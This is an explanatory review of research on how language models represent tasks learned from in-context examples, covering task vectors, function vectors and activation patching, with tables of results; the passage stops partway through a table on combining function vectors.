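# How language models represent tasks learned from examples in the prompt, and how far those representations can be read and controlled

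## Learning from examples in the prompt, and how researchers look inside

In-context learning is the performance of a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training settled. The usual way to fit a neural network to a new task is to adjust those numbers on labelled data. With in-context learning the data stand in the text itself, and the model continues the text:

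```
France → Paris
Japan → Tokyo
Peru →
```

A model that performs the task continues with "Lima". Each completed line is a demonstration, an input paired with its output. "Peru" is the query, the new input that the model must answer. The arrow after "Peru" is the final prompt token, the last token before the answer. A token is a word, word fragment or symbol that the model handles as one unit. Without the first two lines, the prompt is "Peru →". This is a zero-shot prompt, which has a query but no demonstrations, and a currency, a language or another country would be as good a continuation as "Lima".

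The word "capital" doesn't appear in the full prompt, but the model's activity must differ between a prompt that calls for capitals and one that calls for languages, because the answers differ. Any activity that carries information about which task the prompt calls for counts as a task representation. It is much less clear whether that activity is in one place or many, and whether anyone can read it or change it in a controlled way. Researchers need a model's weights to find out, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models of roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters (a parameter is one weight), on tasks with short answers.

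### What the examples convey

Two lines about countries carry several kinds of information at once. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, separated four:

- the domain of the inputs (names of countries);
- the set of possible answers (names of cities);
- the format (a name, an arrow, a name, a line break);
- the rule that pairs each input with its output (a country with its own capital).

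When people say a model "learns the task", they usually mean that it learns the rule, which is the part of the task the prompt specifies least well. "Largest city" fits both demonstrations as well as "capital" does, and it also gives the answer Lima. The two rules give different answers only for a query such as Australia, whose capital is not its largest city.

Min and colleagues tested how much the rule linking inputs to labels matters. They gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced every correct label with one drawn at random from the possible labels, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Across six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, performance mostly fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Other changes lowered it more. Replacing the real inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered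 performance by 3 to 16 points in several set-ups, and replacing the real labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Demonstrations that did not pair inputs with labels were about as useful as none. Min and colleagues concluded that, if learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels, the models do not learn new tasks from a prompt.

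The strong form of that conclusion has not held up. Even in the 2022 results, the average hid some large drops. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on one dataset of financial sentences. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that the size of the effect depends on the experimental set-up, including how wordy the prompt template is and how large the model is. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) repeated the test with every number of demonstrations that fits in the prompt, and measured the probability of the label as well as accuracy. Where a model given correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always made its predictions worse. The largest model, LLaMa-2 with 70 billion parameters, got worse on all nine tasks.

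Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier study found so little effect. It measured accuracy, which changes less than probability; it used at most 16 demonstrations; only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters; and on some tasks the models may have been close to guessing already, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Kossen and colleagues also built a task that could not have been in any model's training data, which was to tell two of the paper's authors apart by their private messages to each other. LLaMa-2 models learned the task from the prompt.

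Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, reconcile most of these findings by distinguishing task recognition, where the demonstrations call up a task the model already has from training, from task learning, where the model picks up a new mapping from the prompt. Recognition alone gave respectable scores, but they didn't improve with larger models or more demonstrations. Task learning emerged in larger models and improved with more demonstrations.

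Swapping the labels, so that every positive review is marked "negative", is a harsher test than randomizing them. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) found that small models kept answering by the labels' usual meanings, while large ones followed the swapped labels. Accuracy against the true labels fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent for OpenAI's text-davinci-002. They interpreted this as an ability that emerges only at scale. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found a more gradual change across four base models of the Qwen3 family. At 0.6 billion parameters, the influences of the demonstrations and the labels' usual meanings cancelled out, while at 8 billion the model favoured the swapped label by 1.05 nats (natural-log units), or nearly three to one. Both influences grew with model size, but that of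 the demonstrations grew faster.

So small models can follow swapped labels on some tasks, and *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports the same result for models with just over a billion parameters, including some without attention. But the skill is not general. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports severe difficulty when "yes" and "no" are swapped in a puzzle about whether a walk returns to its start.

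The set of possible answers now looks even more important than it did in 2022. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight demonstrations that all carried the same label, then tested them on items of the other class. Accuracy fell to 12 percent or less. With a mixture of nonsense labels (foo, bar, vex, nit, orb), four models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog", the sensible answer. Format also had a strong effect, with labels such as "very positive" raising the probability of "very" as the next word from under 0.001 to at least 0.74.

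Any experiment that seems to move a task from one prompt to another may have transferred the rule, or it may have transferred the answer set or the format. A test with few possible answers can easily fail to show which.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one running vector for each token of the prompt. If every name, arrow and line break is one token, the prompt about capitals has ten positions. The layers work one after another, and each adds its output to the running vector instead of overwriting it. This vector is the residual stream, and h(ℓ,p) stands for its value at layer ℓ and position p:

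h(ℓ,p) = h(ℓ−1,p) + Σᵢ aᵢ(ℓ,p) + m(ℓ,p)

Here aᵢ is the contribution of attention head i, and m is the contribution of a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions. Each head gives the current token and every earlier token a weight, with the weights summing to one, and copies a mix of their information in those proportions.

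Attention heads cannot read from later positions, so the vector at "Tokyo" can reflect Japan and the whole line about France, but not Peru. The vector at the last arrow, position 10, can draw on the whole prompt, and the model computes the probabilities of the answer from that vector's final value. Anything the demonstrations contribute to the answer must therefore reach position 10 by the last layer, through one route or several.

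A site is one combination of layer and position. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model often used in this research, has 28 layers with 24 heads each, for a total of 672 heads. Even a ten-token prompt has 280 sites.

### Probing, ablation and patching

A probe is a classifier trained to read a fact from a model's activity. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) used a very simple one. They averaged the vectors at a given site for each of eight tasks, then assigned each new vector to the task with the nearest average. The probe was right every time at the last token of the last demonstration. This may not be impressive, since a word such as "Tokyo" is nearly enough to identify the task by itself. A probe also establishes only that the information is present. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the vector at the same token with the average from another task, the model never switched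 to that task at any of the 28 layers they tried.

Ablation removes or scrambles activity to test whether the model needs it. The result depends heavily on what replaces that activity. Zeros are convenient, but *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, warns that they put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Averages can do the same. Gao and Gao kept a set of heads they had identified and replaced the output of all the others, at the position where the answer forms, with averages. When the averages came from ordinary text, keeping the chosen heads worked no better than keeping random heads or none at all. With values from closely matched prompts, a slightly larger set kept about 60 percent of the preference for the correct label, while random heads kept little or none of it.

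Ablation can also lower performance without damaging the task representation. Cheng and Zhang found that adding noise to the first token of the query at layers 0 to 14 removed 53 to 100 percent of the accuracy. They infer that the query position is necessary. But that token also identifies the word the model has to work on. Noise at "Peru" would ruin the answer even if the representation of "give the capital" were intact.

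Activation patching replaces activity at chosen sites with activity recorded from another run:

h_target(ℓ,p) ← h_source(ℓ,p′)

The two positions p and p′ usually play the same role in their prompts. For instance, both may be the final arrow. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of the swap determines what the experiment tests. Putting activity from a working prompt into one where the behaviour is missing tests sufficiency, while the reverse swap tests necessity. In the running example, a researcher might record the vector at the last arrow of a prompt about capitals and put it into "Peru →". If the model then answers "Lima", the vector was sufficient. The recorded prompt should end with a different country, because a vector taken after "Peru" could contain the finished answer instead of the task.

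The two tests often disagree. Liu patched attention heads in Pythia-1B, to undo the damage done by demonstrations that all share one label, and measured recovery as

(P_patched − P_damaged) / (P_healthy − P_damaged)

where P is the probability of the correct answer. Four heads out of 128 recovered 87.6 percent. Yet when Liu set to zero the heads that pushed hardest for the wrong label, the damage stayed. Activity can thus be sufficient without being necessary, most simply because other routes do the same work. The example is not quite clean, since Liu chose the heads for the two tests by different methods and only one head clearly belongs to both groups.

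Failed patches also need careful interpretation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists three ways patching can mislead: the new activity may not fit the activity around it, several redundant circuits may exist, or the behaviour may depend on a wider subspace than one vector covers. Cheng and Zhang's scoring could also miss partial effects, because they counted an intervention as a transfer only if the output became correct for the other task. A patch that made that output more likely, but not the most likely, would score zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends using at least one continuous measure for this reason.

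Good controls settle some of these doubts. Using short sentences and invented labels, Gao and Gao replaced the sentence in one demonstration with one of the opposite class and kept the label the same. The preference for the correct label fell by 2.87 nats, whereas substituting a different sentence of the same class and length changed it by only 0.08 nats. The effect therefore came from the sentence's class, which is relevant to the task, rather than from the change in wording.

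### Three senses of "distributed"

Researchers call task representations localised or distributed without always meaning the same thing.

The task may be spread across several token positions, so in the running example "Paris" and "Tokyo" would carry it jointly. Cheng and Zhang found that replacing the output of one demonstration had no effect, whereas replacing the outputs of all five at once, at layer 8, switched the model to the other task in 94 percent of cases for the best-studied pair of tasks. The average over all 56 pairs was only 16.7 percent, so the method is far from general.

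In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao describe about ninety attention heads that bring label information to the final prompt token. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a preference of 1.3 nats needs at least seven of them. The heads are also not copies of one another. When Gao and Gao switched off 17 of the 20 main heads and amplified the other three by a factor of four, they recovered about half of what was lost with one kind of label and almost none with another.

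Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested prompts that call for several outputs, in some cases with a different task for each. They found that a vector from a single token sometimes covers only one independent subtask. They call the part of the task that a vector covers its task scope. A prompt that asked for a country's capital and then its currency might need two vectors, one after the other.

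A representation can be local in one sense and distributed in another. Gao and Gao's heads all write to one position, so that step is local over positions and distributed over heads. A task vector is the residual-stream vector at the final prompt token, which researchers reuse in another prompt. It sits at a single site, but many heads may have written it, and it may represent only half of a two-part task. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads. These heads are in several layers, but their sum is added to the residual stream as a single vector.

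The task may also be stored redundantly. If "Paris" and "Tokyo" each hold the whole task, removing either one does no harm, but if each holds only part of it, neither is enough alone. One failed patch cannot distinguish these cases, so the choice of target prompt matters.

### An empty prompt or a conflicting one

Suppose that a vector from the capitals prompt goes into "Peru →". Nothing there competes with it. If it holds enough of the task, "Lima" can follow, even if it was one copy among many in the prompt it came from. Now suppose that the same vector goes into a prompt about languages:

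```
France → French
Japan → Japanese
Peru →
```

Activations at other positions still carry information about the language task, and later layers can retrieve it again. If the model answered "Lima", that would show that the patched vector outweighs this information. An answer of "Spanish" would show only that it does not, and the vector might still contain the complete task.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson ran both kinds of test at the final arrow in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). When they placed a vector into a prompt without demonstrations, the model performed the vector's task. They also placed vectors into prompts whose demonstrations showed a different task on the same kind of input. For example, they placed a vector for capital letters into a prompt whose demonstrations gave the next letter of the alphabet. In three such pairs of tasks, the model gave the injected task's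 answer in 77, 78 and 95 percent of cases.

Cheng and Zhang got 0 percent from single patches into conflicting prompts, but this does not refute Hendel and colleagues. Cheng and Zhang patched the last token of the demonstrations and the first token of the query, never the final prompt token, and they used different models and mostly different tasks. The results plausibly differ because a patch at "Tokyo" leaves "Paris" unchanged, whereas by the middle layers the last arrow already contains much of the information from the demonstrations, so a patch there replaces that information when few layers remain to recover it. Three pairs of tasks are weak evidence for this explanation, but they do show that demonstrations do not always overpower a single vector.

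## The task vector at the last token before the answer

Hendel and colleagues claim more than that a vector at the last arrow can influence the answer. They propose that in-context learning happens in two separate steps: the model compresses the demonstrations into one vector, then applies that vector to the query. With S for the demonstrations, x for the query and T for the whole transformer, the claim is

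T([S, x]) = f(x; θ(S))

The left side is the model's ordinary output for the full prompt. On the right, θ(S) is the task vector, which depends on the demonstrations but not on the query. The function f is what the remaining layers compute from the query and the task vector, without using the demonstrations again. The name "task vector" comes from earlier work, where it instead meant a direction in a model's weights.

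Attention heads in every layer can read from both the demonstrations and the query, so a transformer could instead compare "Peru" directly with "France" and "Japan" and build its answer from the most similar examples. It would then never form a rule separate from the query. Hendel and colleagues propose an alternative based on statistical learning theory, where a learning algorithm uses data to pick one function from a family and a parameter θ identifies that function. For a linear function h(x; θ) = θ·x, anyone who has θ can compute the output without the data. If the task vector plays the same role as θ, the model should be able to answer the query without the demonstrations.

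### The patching procedure

An ordinary run of the model can't test this, because the vector at the last arrow may already depend on the query and the later layers can still read the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues therefore split the run in two:

1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Kenya →" when the real query is "Peru".
2. Record the residual-stream vector at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ.
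3. Run the model on "Peru →" alone, and replace the vector at the arrow after layer L with θ.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check the answer.

The dummy query keeps the answer "Lima" out of the vector. If a vector recorded after "Kenya" contains a finished answer, the patched model should output "Nairobi", which counts as an error. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query, which would make a dummy query unnecessary, but that performed poorly.

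The short prompt in step 3 contains no demonstrations. The patch also overwrites everything the model had computed at the arrow up to layer L, so any other symbol could replace the arrow. From layer L on, the model can use only θ and the activity at "Peru".

The procedure doesn't specify the layer L, so Hendel and colleagues tried different layers and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a development set, data set aside for such choices. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all the models, although they had between 28 and 60 layers. An intermediate peak would be expected because the representation at the arrow contains little information from the demonstrations in early layers, while late in the run few layers remain to apply the task to "Peru".

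### How much of the task the vector recovers

The experiments covered 18 tasks: six on letters and lists, and four each on translation, grammar and factual knowledge. Every answer was a single token. The seven models were LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-J with 6 billion, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. Averaged over tasks, the patched models kept about 80 to 90 percent of their ordinary in-context accuracy, while models given only the query reached 10 to 20 percent.

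The averages cover a lot of variation, as these accuracies from Hendel and colleagues show:

| Model | Task | Query alone | Query with task vector | Full demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA 13B | Present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| LLaMA 13B | Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA 30B | First item of a list | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
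| LLaMA 30B | Last item of a list | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Spanish to English | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | English to Spanish | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

The vector for past tenses scores as well as demonstrations do, but the one for English to Spanish in the smallest Pythia model scores far lower. Translation into Spanish transfers better in LLaMA 13B, which scored 0.78 with the vector and 0.82 with demonstrations. The score for giving the first item of a list is very weak evidence that the vector carries the task, because LLaMA 30B gives that answer without being shown any task.

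A good score could also come from a vector that carried only the set of possible answers or their format. This is hard to rule out for capitals, because a vector that meant "name a city that goes with this country" would often lead to the capital anyway. The letter tasks are better evidence that the vector carries the mapping itself. "Answer with a letter" doesn't pick out one letter of 26, yet five of the seven models scored at least 0.94 on the next letter when they had the vector. They scored only 0.22 to 0.56 on the previous letter, though some of them also struggled with it when they had the demonstrations. A model could know nearly all 18 tasks from training, so the results are mainly about what Pan and colleagues call task recognition. They are weak evidence about mappings that a model has to learn from the prompt.

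*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) confirms the basic result on a knowledge task, using a vector averaged over many prompts. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations used to make the vector, and with three or more, the patched model did as well as one that had the demonstrations in its prompt. The paper also tests a different intervention, patching the answers inside the demonstrations.

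### The vector against the demonstrations

Patching into conflicting prompts is a harder test because the later layers can still attend to the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues injected a vector for one task (B) into prompts whose demonstrations showed another (A), and also measured accuracy on A without the injection.

| Demonstrations (task A) | Injected vector (task B) | Accuracy on A, no injection | Accuracy on B, with injection |
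|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Suppose the demonstrations are "a → b" and "k → l", and the query is "f". The model would normally answer "g", but with the injected vector it usually answers "F". A blend of the two tasks would give "G", so the vector seems to have replaced the rule and not just the style of the answer. This is the strongest evidence that an experimenter can set the task at the final prompt token alone, even when the rest of the prompt calls for a different task.

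Of the three pairs, I would rely mostly on the upper-case and gerund ones. Given only the query, models tend to return the first item of a list, with accuracies of 0.30 to 0.96, so an injection that merely disrupted "last item" might produce the first item whatever the vector contained. No model produced upper case or gerunds without demonstrations, so disruption alone doesn't explain those results.

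The demonstrations may still have had some effect. Given the vector and an empty prompt, six of the seven models scored at least 0.96 at returning the first item of a list, compared with 0.78 here with conflicting demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations may account for part of such shortfalls. They report only task B accuracy for the conflicting runs, so the misses could be answers to task A or answers that fit neither task.

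### Clusters and word lists

If θ represents the task, it should change little when the demonstrations or the dummy query change. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane and tries to keep neighbours together. Each task formed its own cluster, and tasks of the same category lay near each other. The original high-dimensional vectors were also closer together for the same task than for different tasks.

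This shows that the vectors are stable, but not that they contain a rule. Prompts about French words and prompts about countries differ in their inputs, answers and format, and any of these differences could produce separate clusters. Tasks that share their inputs, such as forming the past tense or the gerund of a verb, allow a fairer comparison, though their answers still differ in form.

Hendel and colleagues also applied the logit lens, which puts intermediate activity through the model's output layer to see which tokens score highest. For French to English in LLaMA 13B, the top 20 tokens included "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. They also included "Mason", "immer" and "Wiel". For capitals, the top tokens included "capital" and "cities", along with Paris, Madrid and London.

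These lists establish very little, because a reader who knows the task can usually find a few fitting words among 20, and many of the best matches are possible answers. GPT-J's list for capitals is mostly names of cities, and its list for gerunds contains words such as "getting" and "storing", so both could reflect the answer set alone. A vector can also evidently induce a task without projecting to words that describe it. In Pythia 12B, the list for capitals is "the", "in", "a" and a string of single letters, yet that model's vectors worked. Its gerund vector gave an accuracy of 0.86, and its French-to-English vector 0.68, compared with 0.80 from the demonstrations.

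### When small models form a task vector

It is hard to tell from pretrained language models why such a vector exists, because researchers can't easily vary how those models were trained. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch. In their main experiment, each prompt is a series of inputs and outputs, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, ..., where y = w·x and w is a hidden list of six numbers. Every prompt has its own w, which the model must work out from the examples to find the task. The standard model had three layers and saw up to 63 examples.

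Yang, Lin and colleagues use "task vector" more broadly than Hendel and colleagues do. They record the activity at an answer token y and insert it at a special token in front of a new query. With 50 prompts per task, this gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing, so the vector contained information about w. It still did somewhat worse than the examples themselves, and with only one prompt per task it did no better than guessing.

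Whether a task vector could be extracted depended on the format of the training prompts. When Yang, Lin and colleagues trained small models on prompts with an extra token between x and y, where Hendel and colleagues had used an arrow, none of four extraction methods found a usable task vector. They suggest that language models have learned from ordinary text what an arrow means and summarise the task at that token, whereas in the small models the extra token is just a placeholder. This is still a hypothesis, but it suggests that the final prompt token gets its role from training rather than from the transformer architecture itself.

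The clarity of the task vector also depended on the model's depth. In the three-layer model, it was clearest at the second layer. With five or six layers, no single layer consistently held much of the task, and with eight layers, accuracy under patching was close to guessing, although the models still solved the problem from examples. Wider models had weaker task vectors on this regression problem but clearer ones on a problem where the model had to identify one of nine arithmetic rules. In some set-ups, the vector was clearest around the fourth example in the prompt and then dispersed. Restricting attention to the last few tokens kept it steadier but slightly reduced accuracy.

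Yang, Lin and colleagues think larger models can estimate the regression answer directly from the examples, without first storing w. If so, a model with enough capacity may not need a compact vector to do in-context learning.

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tracked how task representations form during training. Their 12-layer transformer learned four families of regression problems, each of which used a different 4 of 16 input dimensions. At first the model's activations were similar for all four families, and the model treated every problem as 16-dimensional. Then the activations for one family became distinct from the rest, and the model began to solve that family with the more efficient four-dimensional method. At this stage, patching in another family's average activations raised the error sharply if the two families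 were already distinct, but did little harm if they were not. By the end of training all four were distinct, and any swap between them increased the error.

So the model learned to tell the tasks apart at the same time as it learned to treat them differently. Families that shared dimensions never fully separated. Distinct vectors also did not appear when Han and colleagues mixed linear, sparse linear and other regression problems that one algorithm could mostly solve. This may help explain why task vectors work unevenly in language models, whose tasks overlap a good deal. Han and colleagues report the same link between how separable tasks are and how well the model performs them in context in Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-7B.

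Training can also produce a strong vector on purpose. Yang, Lin and colleagues added a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = Σᵢ [ error(M(Pᵢ), yᵢ₊₁) + error(M(x′; hᵢ), y′) ]

The first term is the model M's error on the next answer yᵢ₊₁, given a prompt Pᵢ with i examples. The second is its error on a new query x′, with correct answer y′, when the examples are replaced by hᵢ, the vector recorded at a chosen layer after example i. In eight-layer models, ordinary training had produced vectors with almost no task information that could be patched in. Adding the second term let the model perform nearly as well with the vector as with the examples. This worked for middle and late layers but not for the earliest ones, and ordinary in-context performance stayed about the same.

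The models with trained vectors often performed better on unfamiliar prompts, such as when the rule changed partway through, but worse when the inputs or weights were much larger than in training. The extra term rewards a vector that works after injection, and a model could satisfy it while still using the examples directly in ordinary use. The improvement on unfamiliar prompts is some evidence that the vector plays a part in ordinary use too, but these are tiny models on synthetic problems.

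### What a successful patch leaves open

Single-token answers are a favourable case, because the model needs the task only once. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, applied the same procedure to 3,096 varied tasks in Llama-3-8B and had another language model grade the answers. Layer 15 worked best, consistent with the earlier results, but its average correctness score was still below 3 out of 10. The vector worked well for some longer answers, including a sentence translated into French, but when the task was to label each word's part of speech, the patched model just repeated the sentence. Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores, so the vector often conveyed the kind of answer better than the answer itself. On a task with several fields to fill in, a single vector at the arrow made almost no difference.

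Choosing L on a development set guards against picking a layer that did well by luck, but it still selects the layer where patching succeeds, which may not be where the model normally determines the task. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained vectors directly, adjusting them until the model answered queries correctly without demonstrations. In Llama-3.1-8B, these vectors did better than extracted ones at every layer. They had some effect even in late layers, where extracted vectors fail, and also worked at the fourth token of the prompt. Later layers can therefore use a task signal inserted where the model may never produce one itself. Hendel and colleagues' vectors are better evidence of how the model represents a task, because they come from the model's own activity and the conflict test shows that changing them changes the task. But neither patching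 nor the conflict test establishes that the model normally determines the task at layer L.

Hendel and colleagues also don't explain how the model builds θ or how later layers use it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that θ is a weighted sum of the demonstrations and acts like one representative example, which would limit what it can express. However the model builds θ, information about France and Japan can reach the last arrow only through attention heads, and patching the finished vector doesn't show which heads carry it.

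## Attention heads that carry the task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for those heads. They first ran an experiment much like Hendel and colleagues'. In GPT-J, they averaged the residual-stream vector at the final prompt token over many prompts that called for antonyms, then added the average at the same position in a zero-shot prompt. When they added it at layer 12, the model gave the right antonym 24.3 percent of the time. The average carried some of the task, but also everything else that had reached that position. They then tried to build a better vector from only the heads that matter most for the answer.

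### From heads to a function vector

For the capitals task, the method works like this:

1. Collect prompts that demonstrate the task and that the model answers correctly. For each attention head, average its output at the final prompt token over these prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers in the demonstrations, so that a prompt might read "France → Tokyo, Japan → Paris, Peru →". Record the probability of "Lima".
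3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Record how much the probability of "Lima" rises.
4. Repeat this for every head, average the rise over prompts and tasks, and rank the heads.
5. Add up the average outputs of the top heads. The sum is the function vector.
6. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the final token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

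Write aᵢ(p) for the output of head i on prompt p, p₁ to pₙ for the prompts that demonstrate task t, p̃ for a shuffled prompt and y for the correct answer. Then

āᵢ(t) = (1/n) Σₖ aᵢ(pₖ)

effectᵢ(p̃) = P(y | p̃, with aᵢ ← āᵢ(t)) − P(y | p̃)

v(t) = Σ āᵢ(t), summed over the heads i in A

where A is the set of heads with the largest average effect. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024), which follows this procedure closely, used 100 prompts of ten demonstrations each for the averages and 25 shuffled prompts for the effects. Step 3 needs a separate run for every head and every shuffled prompt, which for a model with 1,024 heads comes to 25,600 runs per task.

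Shuffled prompts are a good choice for ranking heads because they remove only the rule that pairs inputs with outputs. They still show countries, cities and arrows, which Min and colleagues found to be a large part of what demonstrations convey. A head therefore scores well mainly by supplying the missing rule. The vector itself can also contain the answer set and the format, because the average outputs in step 5 come from intact prompts.

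Todd and colleagues used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, 20 of 1,024 in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 50 in two mid-sized models, and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 with 70 billion. These are 2 to 3 percent of the heads in each model. They scaled the number roughly with model size, so the figure of ten heads partly reflects their choice. The set A is the same for all tasks, and only the averages differ. In GPT-J, the top heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, and at the final prompt token they attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo".

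### Accuracy with and without the vector

The main results are averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, capitals of countries, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. The scores cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper demonstrations, so they measure how much of that performance the vector restores.

| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | Shuffled, with function vector | Query alone | Query with function vector |
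|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

On 34 further tasks, the vector gave 46.1 percent accuracy for GPT-J and 74.2 percent for the largest Llama 2 when the prompt contained only the query.

For GPT-J, the function vector did much better than the simple average of the residual stream, which reached 79.5 percent with shuffled demonstrations but only 9.5 percent with the query alone. Selecting heads therefore helps most when the prompt contains only the query. GPT-J still scored 33 points higher with the function vector and shuffled demonstrations than with the function vector and the query alone, probably because the shuffled prompt supplies the format and the possible answers. If so, the ten heads' averages transfer the rule better than they transfer those.

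These scores are not comparable with those of Hendel and colleagues, because Todd and colleagues added their vector to the hidden state at the final token instead of replacing it, and they fixed the layer in advance.

### New formats and ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues tested whether GPT-J's vectors also work in 20 other prompt formats, with different prefixes and separators. The vectors raised average accuracy from 32.3 to 76.2 percent with shuffled demonstrations and from 6.2 to 40.0 percent with the query alone. Accuracy with the vectors was somewhat lower than in the original format in both cases, and it varied a lot across formats.

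They also added the vectors to ordinary sentences, at the last token of the prompt and at each token the model generated. Given "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x within five tokens 0.3 percent of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7 percent of the time with it. Across five such sentences, accuracy with the vector ranged from 46.0 to 67.7 percent. The scoring is lenient because the antonym may appear anywhere in those five tokens, but without the vector it almost never appeared.

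The model sometimes went on to translate the rest of the sentence when given the English-to-French vector, although the demonstrations contained only single words. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector captured more than the task it came from. A simpler reading is that part of the vector makes the model continue in French, which would also help it translate single words.

### Whether the vector is a list of likely answers

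A function vector might only make certain words more probable. The logit lens partly supports this idea. In GPT-J, the top five words for the capitals vector are Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, and those for the plurals vector are all plural nouns. The antonym vector gives "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal, but the French vector gives fragments with no clear meaning.

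Todd and colleagues tested the idea by trying to rebuild each vector from its words. They optimised a new vector until the output layer assigned it the same probabilities as the original, first for the 100 likeliest words and then for the whole vocabulary of about 50,000. The match was nearly perfect in both cases. They then used the rebuilt vectors in place of the originals, on queries without demonstrations:

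| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Vectors rebuilt from only the top 100 words are almost useless for antonyms, capitalisation and French. Capital cities are the exception, as one would expect if "name a city" is most of the information the model needs for that task. Vectors rebuilt from all words do better on most tasks, but this is weak evidence that words are what matters. Fifty thousand probabilities constrain a vector much more tightly than a list of likely answers does, so the optimisation may have recovered much of the original vector.

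Adding a function vector in the late layers has almost no effect, which also counts against the word-list idea. If the vector merely raised the probability of some words, it should work at least as well close to the output. Later layers must therefore process it.

The other is a short proof about antonyms. Researchers have long known that differences between word vectors can encode relations, so that adding one fixed vector to the vector for a country lands near its capital. Suppose a fixed vector v did this for antonyms. Then

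big + v = small and small + v = big

Substituting the first equation into the second gives big + 2v = big, so v must be zero, which would make "big" and "small" the same vector. No fixed offset between word vectors can therefore produce antonyms in both directions, yet a fixed function vector does lead the model to produce them. The function vector must trigger a computation that depends on the query.

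### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors behave like the parts of a task, researchers should be able to combine them. Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item (Italy), another to give the capital of the first item (Rome), and a third to copy the last item (France). Todd and colleagues built a vector for the capital of the last item (Paris) from those three:

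v(last, capital) = v(first, capital) + v(last, copy) − v(first, copy)

They did this for eight tasks in GPT-J and compared the result with a vector extracted from demonstrations of the combined task and with the demonstrations themselves. The scores here include every query, even those the model could not answer from demonstrations.

| Task, applied to the last item | Demonstrations | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
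|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Capitalise the first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Capitalise the word | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
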